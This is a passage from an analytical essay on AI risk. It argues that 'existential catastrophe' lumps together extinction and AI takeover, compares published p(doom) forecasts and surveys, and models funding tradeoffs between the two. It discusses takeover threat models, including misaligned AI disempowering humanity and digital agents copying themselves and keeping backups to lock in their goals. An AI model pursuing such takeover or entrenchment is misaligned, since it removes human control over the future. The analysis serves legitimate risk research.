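| Prevent some takeovers but make others cruel | 19% | About −3.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The project that makes takeovers milder gains twice as much as the one that prevents some catastrophes, but somebody following maxipok would see no point in it. The last project might be an alignment method that usually helps but sometimes produces an AI with nearly the right goals. It cuts the chance of takeover by one percentage point, which gains 0.5. But in three of the remaining 19 points, the takeover leaves a future worth −20, which loses 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. By the standard of maxipok, this project is as good as the first, even though it makes the future worse by 0.1 overall.

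We can use the same figures to estimate how similar catastrophes must be before we can safely ignore their differences. Cutting the risk by one percentage point gains 0.5. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, raising the average residual value by 2.5 gains just as much, and 2.5 is only 5% of the 50 that a good future is worth. So even differences in residual value that are small compared with the value of a good future can change our priorities, depending on how easily we can affect the risk and the residual value.

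### Counting only survival

Some people defend maxipok without relying on Dichotomy. They think that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, because the effects of even world wars and global dictatorships eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi call this persistence scepticism. They argue that it makes extinction the only disaster with lasting effects, and so leads to a narrower rule, Max-PS, which is to maximise the probability that civilisation originating with humans survives.

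Anyone who followed Max-PS would have no reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI that took over would continue a civilisation that humans began, even if it killed every human. Ord, however, ranks alignment as the highest priority. The table shows which of the six cases someone following each rule would try to prevent, using Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe for maxipok.

| Case | Maxipok | Max-PS |
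|---|---|---|
| ASTEROID | Prevent | Prevent |
| PANDEMIC | Prevent | Prevent |
| EMPTY TAKEOVER | Prevent | No reason to prevent |
| RESERVE TAKEOVER | Prevent if the AI's civilisation achieves little of the possible value | No reason to prevent |
| RICH TAKEOVER | Prevent only if it falls far short of the best future | No reason to prevent |
| CRUEL TAKEOVER | Prevent | No reason to prevent |

Few people will accept the right-hand column, because they would have to believe that a civilisation of unfeeling machines, or one built on torture, would in the long run become about as good as ours would have been.

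It would be very risky to assume that an AI takeover would be temporary. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and reload an earlier version to check whether their goals have changed. Human rulers could also use AI to make their own power permanent. A dictator who expected to last ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and get advanced AI within those twenty. None of this rules out a sceptic's objection that an AI's goals will drift as people's do, because even a machine with fixed goals keeps learning, and new evidence may change what it takes those goals to mean.

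*Existential risk, and an alternative framework* also distinguishes survival from quality, treating the value of humanity's future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration. In a comment on this model, MacAskill wrote that the two factors should be kept separate because, on some plausible views, improving one is much more important than improving the other. For example, making the future longer gains us nothing if its average value will be zero or negative. ASTEROID shortens the duration, whereas a takeover can drastically change the average value without affecting the duration of civilisation at all. A single category combines these two kinds of loss even for people who care much more about one of them.

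### Replies on behalf of maxipok

Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, accepted that preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end, and recommended the rule partly because altruism is too scarce to waste on ineffective projects. One critic of MacAskill and Assadi argued that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and that we should ask how often it is good advice compared with other simple rules. The critic also thought their precise version of maxipok was much stronger than anything Bostrom had claimed.

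Both points are fair, and they weaken Strong World Government as an objection, since every rule of thumb fails sometimes. But they don't help with choices between catastrophes. Maxipok gives no guidance to someone deciding whether to cut the risk of takeover or the risk of extinction by one percentage point. They could add a tie-breaker, such as preventing the worse catastrophe when the probabilities are equal. But the tie-breaker would not have stopped them from choosing the project that made some takeovers cruel, because the probabilities in that case were not equal.

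The same critic suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the things that could permanently move us away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, and following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. This is much more plausible than the strict version and may be enough for many decisions. But if a good future is worth 50, "less than 10%" means anything below 5. Futures in that range can differ by twice the 2.5 points that mattered in the earlier example, and the range also includes every future worse than nothing.

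A reader of Forethought's summary objected that maxipok is of little use unless we know how to reduce existential risk. For example, we could try to stop AI development, or continue it and hope to solve alignment before less careful people build a dangerous system. Any rule about the long-term future has this problem. It is also another reason to compare catastrophes, because stopping AI might reduce the risk of takeover but leave us without AI's help against engineered diseases.

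The best practical argument for maxipok is that people can cooperate on it. Rival governments might agree not to do anything that would end the world, even if they could never agree on which values should shape the future. Sharmake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that people differ so much about which futures are desirable that "making the future go well" depends on ethical assumptions many of them won't share.

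That is a good reason to prefer simple goals, but it doesn't favour a single category defined by lost value. Governments can agree that they don't want everyone to die and don't want to lose control to machines without first agreeing on what makes a future good. To decide whether RESERVE TAKEOVER is an existential catastrophe, they would need that kind of agreement, which Sharmake thinks is unattainable. A treaty that named extinction and takeover separately would be only a few words longer, and its signatories could much more easily tell whether anyone had broken it.

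## How forecasts and surveys word the outcome

Journalists often ask AI researchers for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster. "Doom" can mean that everyone dies, that machines take control, or that the future is permanently bad for some other reason, so two researchers who give the same number may expect very different outcomes.

### Christiano's separate estimates

In 2023, after people misinterpreted figures he had given on a podcast, Paul Christiano published separate estimates for several outcomes. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, with 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for takeover by the smarter systems that those AIs go on to build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars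 and terrorism. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years. That figure adds the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

A newspaper could quote 20%, 22% or 46% as Christiano's p(doom), but none of these is his probability of human extinction. He used "most humans" to mean more than half. Most people could die without humanity going extinct, so his figures imply at most an 11% chance that takeover causes extinction within those ten years. Reading the 22% as the chance of extinction would at least double the chance his figures imply for that period. He also thought there was a good chance that AI would take over without killing everyone.

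Christiano's 11% covers only deaths in the first ten years, so dividing it by his 22% chance of takeover, which gives half, may understate the share of takeovers in which most people die. If there were a further 3% chance that an AI took over and killed most people later, the share would be 14/22, or about 64%. Christiano warned against taking the numbers too precisely, since he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. His estimates also assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, he would have put takeover by human-built systems at about 50% instead of 15%.

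### Forecasts of a ruined future

In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at 1 in 10, a figure that covers dystopia as well as extinction. He used the same outcome for the other risks in his book, giving engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and all existential risks together 1 in 6. His pandemic figure therefore includes the chance of a disease that leaves survivors but permanently ends civilisation.

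Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 as a chain of six steps. He gave a 65% chance that advanced AI able to plan and act would be feasible by then, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build it, and a 40% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use. He then gave a 65% chance that some of these systems would seek power in very harmful ways, and a 40% chance that this would end in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans. Multiplying these five gives about 5.4%. The sixth step, a 95% chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, lowers the total to about 5.1%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

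None of Carlsmith's six steps requires anyone to die. Yet *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis that criticises the debate for conflating distinct scenarios, describes him as focusing on disempowerment that ultimately leads to human extinction. Readers who see only a percentage in a headline are probably even more likely to make this mistake than careful readers of a long report.

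Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed people working on AI safety in 2021. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical safety research, and how likely it was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 respondents gave median answers of 20% for the first cause and 30% for the second.

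Bensinger had considered asking about "existential risk", but he worried that people would take it to mean extinction. His wording avoids that confusion, though the word "drastically" led to the dispute over thresholds described earlier. Oddly, a respondent who took the question literally would also have to leave RICH TAKEOVER out of the total, where an AI kills everyone and then builds a civilisation about as good as the best we could have achieved.

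### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers, has changed the wording of its questions. In 2016 it asked about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, and the worst of the five possible outcomes was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median researcher gave that outcome a 5% probability. Because extinction was only an example, respondents had to decide whether a takeover with survivors also counted as extremely bad.

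In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In both years, the median answer was 5% when the cause given in the question was "future AI advances" and 10% when it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports the 2023 results.

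The second cause is narrower than the first, since any loss of control over advanced AI would result from advances in AI. It can't be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Mentioning loss of control may have brought to mind a scenario that the vaguer wording didn't. If a few words about the cause can double the median, we shouldn't expect answers to stay the same when the outcome changes too.

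The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" also leaves RESERVE TAKEOVER to each respondent's judgment. One researcher might think that losing control of the future forever is as severe as extinction, even if people live comfortably, while another might find the comparison absurd. The first will then give a higher probability even if both expect the same events.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) similarly combined outcomes, asking about extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from *unimpeded* AI development. It matched the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The participants had chosen to attend a talk and were not a panel of experts. Their answers are conditional on AI development being unimpeded. Suppose someone gives 60% on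 that condition, thinks there is an even chance that governments will intervene, and expects intervention to remove the danger. Their overall estimate is then 30%.

Replies to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* don't always forecast the outcome in its title. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a 2.6% chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". Its author's probability that misaligned AI kills everyone can be no higher than that, and could be much lower. In another online debate, about how many people a takeover would kill, one participant gave 29% to a category that combined outright extinction with a tiny fraction of humanity living on in zoo-like conditions. That category groups some versions of RESERVE TAKEOVER with extinction without any judgment about which is worse.

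A combined figure also makes it hard to estimate how much value is at stake. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, the expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. On the earlier scale, where the current expected value of the future is 40, extinction loses 40, RESERVE TAKEOVER loses 30 and CRUEL TAKEOVER loses 60. A 10% chance of "extinction or disempowerment" could therefore mean an expected loss of 4, 3 or 6, depending on which outcome the respondent had in mind.

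### Extinction alone

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction separately in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions). *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

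The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. An AI takeover that left a million people alive would therefore not count as extinction, though one that left 4,000 would. The tournament also asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for such a catastrophe caused by AI were 12% among the AI experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. A takeover that killed no one would count towards neither question, so someone who thought it very likely could still have given low answers to both.

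Moorhouse's estimate of well under 1%, mentioned at the start, is for total extinction, so it excludes even a takeover that kills every human.

### The published figures side by side

The group figures in the table are medians.

| Source | Outcome | Does takeover with survivors count? | Who answered | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | "Extremely bad" long-run effects, with extinction as the example | Left to the respondent | Machine-learning researchers | 2016 | 5% |
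| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | Yes, if very little potential remains | Ord | 2020 | 10% |
| Bensinger | Future drastically less valuable because AI did not do what its deployers intended | Yes, if the loss is drastic | 44 people working on AI safety | 2021 | 30% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Yes, in nearly all cases | Carlsmith | 2021, revised 2022 | 5%, then over 10% |
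| Persuasion Tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Only if fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI experts; superforecasters | 2022 | 3%; 0.38% |
| AI Impacts | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | Yes, if similarly permanent and severe | AI researchers | 2023 | 5% |
| AI Impacts | The same, from inability to control AI | Yes, if similarly permanent and severe | AI researchers | 2023 | 10% |
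| Christiano | AI takeover | Yes | Christiano | 2023 | 22% |
| Christiano | Takeover kills most humans within ten years of powerful AI | Only if more than half have died | Christiano | 2023 | 11% |
| Christiano | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years | Yes | Christiano | 2023 | 46% |
| Christiano | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | Only if more than half have died | Christiano | 2023 | 20% |

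Respondents gave these figures before AI systems could do a skilled person's full day of work unaided, and many would probably answer differently today.

Some more recent surveys of experts report levels of agreement rather than probabilities. Field (2025), in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about "catastrophic risks". An expert could agree with that statement and hold almost any estimate of the probability of extinction or takeover.

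The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* draws on a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. The team asked, "What worries you most about AI?" and concluded from the answers that, contrary to the headlines, existential threats were not most researchers' main worry. An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but a researcher who thought there was a 10% chance of takeover could still name disinformation because it is happening now. The survey measures what comes to mind first, so it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts medians.

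In 2023 YouGov asked the public to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and about 17% chose AI, compared with 55% who chose nuclear war. The 17% is a share of respondents, so it isn't comparable to the 22% probability that Christiano gave to AI takeover in the same year.

### Using "existential risk" for extinction

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, uses "existential risk" to mean only human extinction. He gave his reasons in a podcast about *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report he wrote with David Krueger, and *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* recounts them. He says people disagree much less about what extinction is than about which other futures are as bad. Critch calls the other large dangers "societal-scale risks". He considers them worth working on, and doesn't want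 the people working on them to split over whether their problem is really "existential".

His usage makes comparisons easier, because a disease, a nuclear winter and an AI can all cause the same outcome. People could still disagree about hard cases such as uploaded minds. A larger drawback is that Bostrom's and Ord's broader usage is well established. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also proposes understanding the term mainly as extinction, on the ground that the current AI debate is mostly about that. Because both usages are current, a reader who sees "a 10% existential risk from AI" has to find out which one the author follows.

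How people understand "existential risk" could also matter in law, because courts often give undefined words in a statute their ordinary meaning. In *The ordinary meaning of existential risk*, which the Legal Priorities Project listed among its 2022 papers, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter set out to learn how people ordinarily use the term and how that might inform lawmakers. If a law required companies to limit "existential risk" without defining it, a court might have to decide whether the law applied to an AI that could disempower people without killing them. Legislators can avoid this problem by naming the outcomes they want to prevent.

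### Comparing unlike figures

Mixing figures that use different definitions can distort a comparison between AI and pandemics. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, so he considers AI three times as likely to cause one. The ratio is also three in the Persuasion Tournament, where the AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI and the biology experts gave a 1% chance of extinction from engineered diseases. But if we compare Ord's AI figure with the tournament's disease figure, AI seems ten times as likely. Much of the difference could come from wording, because Ord's AI figure includes disempowerment, while the tournament's disease figure leaves out a disease that permanently ends civilisation but spares a few million people.

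Forecasters disagree about how often a ruined future would involve extinction, so we can't subtract a standard amount for disempowerment from their estimates to get a probability of extinction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. If all of that extinction counts as doom, it makes up at least three-quarters of the total. For Christiano, most people die within ten years of powerful AI in 20/46, or about 43%, of ruined futures, and the share that ends in early extinction must be lower. Christiano's figure for a ruined future is nearly four times Buterin's, yet their probabilities of early extinction could be about the same.

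## Choosing between work on takeover and work on extinction

Suppose a funder can make either AI takeover or total extinction one percentage point less likely, but not both. The choice depends partly on how much better the future would be without each catastrophe.

Let V be the expected value of the future if a particular catastrophe doesn't happen, R its residual value and p its probability. The expected value of the future is then (1 − p)V + pR. Lowering p by 0.01 moves that much probability from R to V, so the gain is

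0.01 × (V − R)

The gain doesn't depend on p, so reducing the risk from 90% to 89% is worth as much as reducing it from 2% to 1%. The table shows the gains when V is 50.

| Catastrophe | Residual value | Gain from preventing one point | Compared with extinction that leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, and nobody replaces us | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Takeover with a moderate residual value | 10 | 0.40 | 80% |
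| Takeover by AIs that do nearly as well as we would | 45 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Takeover that creates great suffering | −50 | 1.00 | 200% |
| Extinction, and others use our resources | 15 | 0.35 | 70% |

The last row allows for another technological species evolving after human extinction. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill thought this was more likely than not, though less than 90% likely, if a disease killed all humans. If the chance is 60% and the new species would do half as well as we would, extinction leaves an expected value of 0.6 × 25 = 15. If takeover leaves 10, reducing takeover risk by a point is then worth slightly more than reducing extinction risk by a point.

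A commenter on *Announcing*, the post that opened a debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, ranked the outcomes similarly. Human control came first, even under a dictator. Next came a world where humans die out but other primates survive and probably develop a civilisation, then a dead Earth, and last misaligned AI takeover. The commenter thought aliens had about an even chance of settling most of the space we would leave empty, and that they would share our preferences much more than the AIs would. Assuming no aliens, the commenter ranked takeover above a dead Earth.

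V can also differ between the two projects. If a pandemic would come before advanced AI, preventing it saves a future in which AI may still take over. Colbourn put the chance that misaligned AI wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% if nobody halts its development, and expected nothing of value to follow. If a future that avoids this is worth 50, the future saved by preventing the pandemic has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 = 5. Reducing pandemic risk by one percentage point is then worth about a tenth as much as reducing takeover risk by one point, although both catastrophes leave nothing of value. For someone this pessimistic, the remaining AI risk affects the comparison far more than a moderate residual value would.

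### The break-even rule

Reducing one risk by a point may cost much more than reducing the other. Write C for the cost of removing one point, with T for takeover and X for extinction. Work on takeover does more good for the money when

C(T) / C(X) < [V − R(T)] / [V − R(X)]

Suppose the future is worth V = 50 without a catastrophe, 0 after extinction, and 10 after a takeover. Reducing takeover risk is then the better choice if removing a percentage point of it costs less than 80% as much as removing a percentage point of extinction risk. That threshold falls to 10% if the future after a takeover is worth 45, and rises to 200% if it is worth −50.

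The same rule gives the residual value a takeover would have to leave before reducing extinction risk became the better choice. If the same money removes either two points of takeover risk or one point of extinction risk, that value must be above 25. It must be above 33 if the ratio is three to one, and above 45 if it is ten to one. A residual value of 10 changes the choice only if takeover risk is between 1 and 1.25 times as easy to reduce as extinction risk, and few people know the costs well enough to say that two projects are that close.

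Moorhouse pointed out in Tremlett's symposium that a low chance of total extinction limits the size of the whole problem. If the chance is 1%, eliminating it raises expected value by 0.5 (0.01 × 50). If the chance of takeover is 10% and takeover leaves a value of 10, removing an eighth of that risk gains just as much (0.0125 × 40).

A large risk can still be a poor target if nobody can do much about it. John argued that alignment may be either easy or hopeless, and that extra work on it makes a difference only between those extremes. If that middle ground is small, reducing takeover risk by even one percentage point could take a great deal of work, however large the risk is. The amount of work needed is much more uncertain than whether the value left after a takeover is 0 or 10.

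Residual value reverses the ranking when it is close to V, which can happen because someone thinks well of AIs or poorly of humans. If V is 12 and R is 10, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point gains 0.02 and cutting extinction risk by the same amount gains 0.12, so takeover risk has to be six times as easy to reduce to be an equally good target. A very bad takeover can reverse the ranking in the other direction. If extinction risk is ten times as easy to reduce and V is 50, takeover becomes the better target only if R is below −450, meaning a future more than nine times as bad as our expected future is good.

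The comparison could also change if much of the future's value would remain after human extinction. In Tremlett's symposium, Maxime Riché, who wrote a series of posts on other spacefaring civilisations, offered two hypotheses: that other civilisations will claim most of the resources we would have used, and that they will produce about as much value with them. If both are largely true, Riché thought, preventing extinction might be worth 75% to 90% less. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then gain 0.05 to 0.125, and the same reduction in the risk of a takeover that leaves a value of 10 would gain three to eight times as much.

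The title of one of Riché's posts, listed in *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), puts the share that others would recover at more than 84%. But Riché told the symposium that this result depends on evidential decision theory, at least to the extent of counting our exact copies elsewhere as choosing along with us. Riché conceded that the claim about resources may be quite wrong if we count only what our own choice causes. John objected that we can steer what humans do but not what aliens do. MacAskill was more sympathetic. The possibility of such recovery had already made him favour improving the future over preventing total extinction, though he thought it could reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten.

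None of this makes misaligned AI an acceptable replacement. John asked whether releasing one would be much like letting another civilisation take over. Riché answered that alien civilisations, like us, have some chance of building AI with good values, whereas a misaligned AI has already turned out without them.

### Four kinds of work

Two of MacAskill's four kinds of work, "better human futures" and "better AI futures", prevent neither takeover nor extinction. The other two are "future at all" and "more human futures". Preventing takeover belongs to the last kind because it makes human control more likely.

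The four correspond to four quantities. Let s be the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future, h the chance that humans control that future, H its value if they do and A its value if AI controls it. If extinction leaves nothing, the expected value is

s × [h × H + (1 − h) × A]

The table shows what small improvements are worth when s is 99%, h is 80%, H is 50 and A is 10.

| Kind of work | Improvement | Gain |
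|---|---|---|
| Future at all | s rises by one percentage point | 0.42 |
| Better human futures | H rises by 1 | 0.79 |
| Better AI futures | A rises by 1 | 0.20 |
| More human futures | h rises by one percentage point | 0.40 |

We can't choose between kinds of work from these gains alone, because raising H by 1 may be much harder or easier than raising h by a point. The choice also depends on who we expect to be in control. If humans have only a 10% chance of keeping control, raising A by 1 gains 0.89, while raising H by 1 gains only 0.10. Someone who expects this has about nine times as much reason to improve an AI-controlled future as to improve a human-controlled one by the same amount, if there is any way to do it.

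John used a simple model to argue for prioritizing better futures over survival. The model assumes a 90% chance of doom, a value of 1 for the default future without doom, and a value of 1,000 for the best attainable future. John calculated that preventing doom multiplies expected value by 10 and securing the best future multiplies it by 100, so preventing doom has to be ten times as tractable to be equally worthwhile.

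The second multiplier is wrong. Expected value starts at 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Preventing doom raises it to 1, a gain of 0.9. Securing the best future for the 10% of cases without doom raises it to 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, a gain of 99.9. Preventing doom would therefore have to be about 111 times as tractable to be equally worthwhile. John's assumptions favour work on better futures more strongly than he realised.

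The model's result depends entirely on those assumptions, though, and John called the factor of 1,000 "super arbitrary". Colbourn replied that nobody could reach the best future without aligning a superintelligent AI, which no one has shown to be possible even in theory. If Colbourn is right, the hardest step in preventing takeover is also the hardest step in reaching the best future, so John can't model work on one as separate from work on the other.

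### Making an AI-controlled future less bad

Hardly anyone works on making AI futures better. MacAskill gives the example of trying to ensure that a misaligned AI "produces a somewhat-better future" than it otherwise would, even if it kills us all. He said that even latent interest in this aim was tiny and that he didn't expect society to devote massive resources to it.

He contrasted this with the demand for survival. The US government values preventing one American death at around $10 million. By that standard, he calculated, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills all of them. Tremlett and another participant objected that officials use the $10 million figure to choose between much smaller projects, and that it doesn't measure what people would pay to avoid extinction. That is a good objection to the trillion-dollar estimate, but MacAskill's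 contrast doesn't depend on the exact figure, because many people want to survive and very few have thought about what an AI should do with the galaxy if it kills them.

Neglect is a reason to investigate a problem, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can solve it. MacAskill's best evidence that people can make progress on a neglected problem is that work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade earlier, when there were few organisations to join or fund, and he was sceptical of it himself. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, added that extinction either happens or doesn't, whereas future agents' values can vary by degrees. One person may be more likely to change those values slightly than to determine whether humanity survives.

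Mogensen worried that the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions would fade over time unless something locked them in. This objection is weaker against work on AI-controlled futures than against most other long-term projects, because a takeover by definition gives AI lasting control. Giving the AI a slightly better goal could therefore make a difference for as long as it rules.

It is harder to say how to give an AI the better goal. Tremlett doubted that we could choose a superintelligent AI's values, because we don't understand present models well and what they write may not reflect their goals. He also knew of no uncontroversial value to give such an AI that basic attempts to control it wouldn't already include. A method that reliably improved an AI's goals might do more good if it were used to prevent the takeover. Work on better AI futures is a distinct project only if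 it aims at something that could succeed after alignment has failed, such as making an AI less likely to create suffering. Even that could backfire, since an AI with nearly the right goals may be more dangerous than one with entirely alien goals.

People could in principle raise the residual value of extinction as well as that of takeover. John wondered whether we could pass on our values to a species that evolved after us, perhaps by leaving it the works of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham and a rugged solar-powered laptop with a language model to translate them. He thought this might be worth one person's time, but it may not be, because the laptop would have to survive for millions of years.

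### The March 2025 debate week

Between 17 and 23 March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that, on the margin, reducing "the chance of our extinction" was better than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two. A note limited the second option to ways of increasing that value other than reducing extinction risk.

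Because "our" covered all Earth-originating intelligent life, the statement set MacAskill's first kind of work against the other three, which include most work on AI safety. An edit to *Announcing* confirmed that it would not count as extinction if conscious AIs killed all humans and went on to live good lives. Anyone who thought this outcome bad and likely might have a reason to vote against prioritising work on extinction.

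*Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) collects the comments people attached to their votes, which show how differently voters classified the same work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had defined existential catastrophe with Ord ten years earlier, thought that AI risk deserved most attention and voted to disagree, because he expected Earth-originating intelligence to usually survive an AI catastrophe and saw literal extinction as mostly a risk from future war. Another user, Robi Rahman, thought Cotton-Barratt must have misread the scale, but Tremlett explained that he hadn't.

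William Kiely instead ignored the definition, saying that it completely changed what the statement would ordinarily mean, and voted "fairly strongly agree". Colbourn also counted takeover as extinction, but reasoned that the AIs would probably be neither alive nor morally valuable. One voter in *Discussion Thread* stayed near the middle, partly because much of the risk from AI involved disempowering people without killing all of them. For that voter, alignment was at least partly a way to improve futures in which we survive.

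*Best of*, the organiser's round-up, presented the final vote as an image rather than as figures. An average would have meant little, because Cotton-Barratt and Kiely took opposite sides although both could have wanted the next researcher to work on AI safety. Some individual votes are informative because the voters explained them. John voted 36% towards disagreement, expecting a spacefaring civilisation to achieve only about 0.0001% of the possible value. In practice, he spent more resources on reducing extinction risk, partly because he did not want to die in his thirties.

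Many of those who favoured preventing extinction did so because they thought it more achievable. A voter called Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Nick Laing asked for examples of work from twenty years ago that aimed at the far future and still mattered. Tremlett thought that most moral views recommend preventing extinction, and that people a century from now may find our vision of a good future objectionable.

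A voter who put the chance of total extinction this century at about 1% favoured a good transition to artificial life. The voter argued that complex land animals have survived every mass extinction for over 350 million years, and that engineers could make AIs at least as hardy as insects. Another user replied that new technology might soon be able to destroy all intelligence, and saw no decisive reason to expect defences to keep up. Both arguments concern total extinction. A world full of hardy AIs would be good evidence that intelligence will survive, but it would not reassure someone worried about takeover.

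One participant noticed that the definition also had a perverse implication. If the survival of a misaligned AI counts as survival, building one could prevent extinction. Someone worried about PANDEMIC could then protect Earth-originating intelligence by releasing an AI with terrible goals before the disease arrived.

Some participants doubted that the choice was useful. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva complained that few projects fall predictably on one side, and that publicly trading extinction against other losses makes the community look out of touch. A commenter on *Announcing* compared takeover to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because surviving it could leave you much worse off. Someone working to prevent takeover doesn't have to decide which of these benefits is larger.

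Someone choosing what to work on next may have to distinguish between takeover and extinction. A user called OscarD suggested in Tremlett's symposium that a focus on extinction favours methods for controlling AI, whereas a focus on the quality of the future makes the rights and welfare of digital minds look more important. If preventing extinction matters less, so does work on asteroids and supervolcanoes. In OscarD's view, the distinction matters more for particular AI projects than for the general aim of handling advanced AI wisely.

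### Barnett's argument about delay

The same distinction affects whether to slow down AI development. According to Barnett, the usual longtermist argument for delay has two steps. The first is Bostrom's argument that safety matters far more than speed. The second is the claim that delay makes AI safer by giving people time for research and regulation.

Barnett objects that the first step works for an asteroid that ends civilisation but not for AI takeover, because a civilisation of AIs would continue. An impartial utilitarian has no basic preference for humans over other beings with welfare, so the usual argument seems to rest on a special attachment to the human species. He compares takeover with the replacement of one generation by the next, in which everyone now alive also dies and others inherit the world. He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay by showing that AIs would lack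 consciousness or create great suffering, but says that advocates of delay rarely argue for such premises.

Barnett thinks delaying advanced AI would do great harm to people now alive, because the technology might cure the diseases of old age. In his example, a ten-year pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which lowers each person's chance of death by one percentage point. He weighs this against the deaths during the pause, about 68 million a year or 680 million in total, which is 8.3% of the world's population.

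This calculation assumes that AI would have prevented all those deaths, including deaths from accidents, as soon as it arrived. If cures took ten years to develop and distribute, a pause would still delay them by ten years, but fewer of the deaths would be preventable. The critic whose earlier figure Barnett had borrowed agreed that a pause does more harm than good if it cuts the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future lives don't count. But the critic had meant the 2% as a defensible minimum, and expected a pause to cut the risk by notably more than one point a year.

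The impartial part of Barnett's argument requires more than the survival of civilisation. Barnett has to hold that AIs would do as well as humans or better, or that we have no idea which would do better. Suppose instead that V is 50 and takeover leaves 45, so that AIs do nearly as well as humans. A pause that cuts the risk of takeover by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The expansion of space removes about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies each year, so a ten-year pause loses about 50 × 10 ÷ 5,000,000,000 = 0.0000001. The gain is 500,000 times the loss, so the argument for delay holds even if takeover would leave most of the value intact.

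He does hold something like the last of these. When a critic said that it was a strong claim to treat AI and human civilisations as equally valuable, he answered that an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgment because this uncertainty is symmetrical. But suspending judgment is hard to turn into a policy if even a slight expected difference in either direction outweighs what is lost by waiting. Treating that difference as exactly zero is also a very precise belief, which conflicts with his view that we know almost nothing.

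The best reply to Barnett, from another critic, gives a reason for a tilt. It argues that we share far more values with the next generation of humans than we are likely to share with AIs, because we have biology and culture in common. If good futures come about mainly because someone aims at them, a future under AI control should be worse by our standards. This argument doesn't require valuing the human species for its own sake. Barnett again points to AIs' training on human material, and adds that "our standards" assumes a human point of view. The first answer is relevant evidence about R. The second is less persuasive, because a utilitarian who wants happiness also has to ask whether those in charge will want it.

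A third objection was that AIs might have no experiences or preferences that matter morally. Barnett replied that economic pressure will favour AIs that act like persons with goals, and that if they had no preferences we would have less reason to fear a takeover. But an AI could pursue a goal well enough to defeat us without feeling anything, as in EMPTY TAKEOVER, and utilitarians who care only about experience would give its goals no weight.

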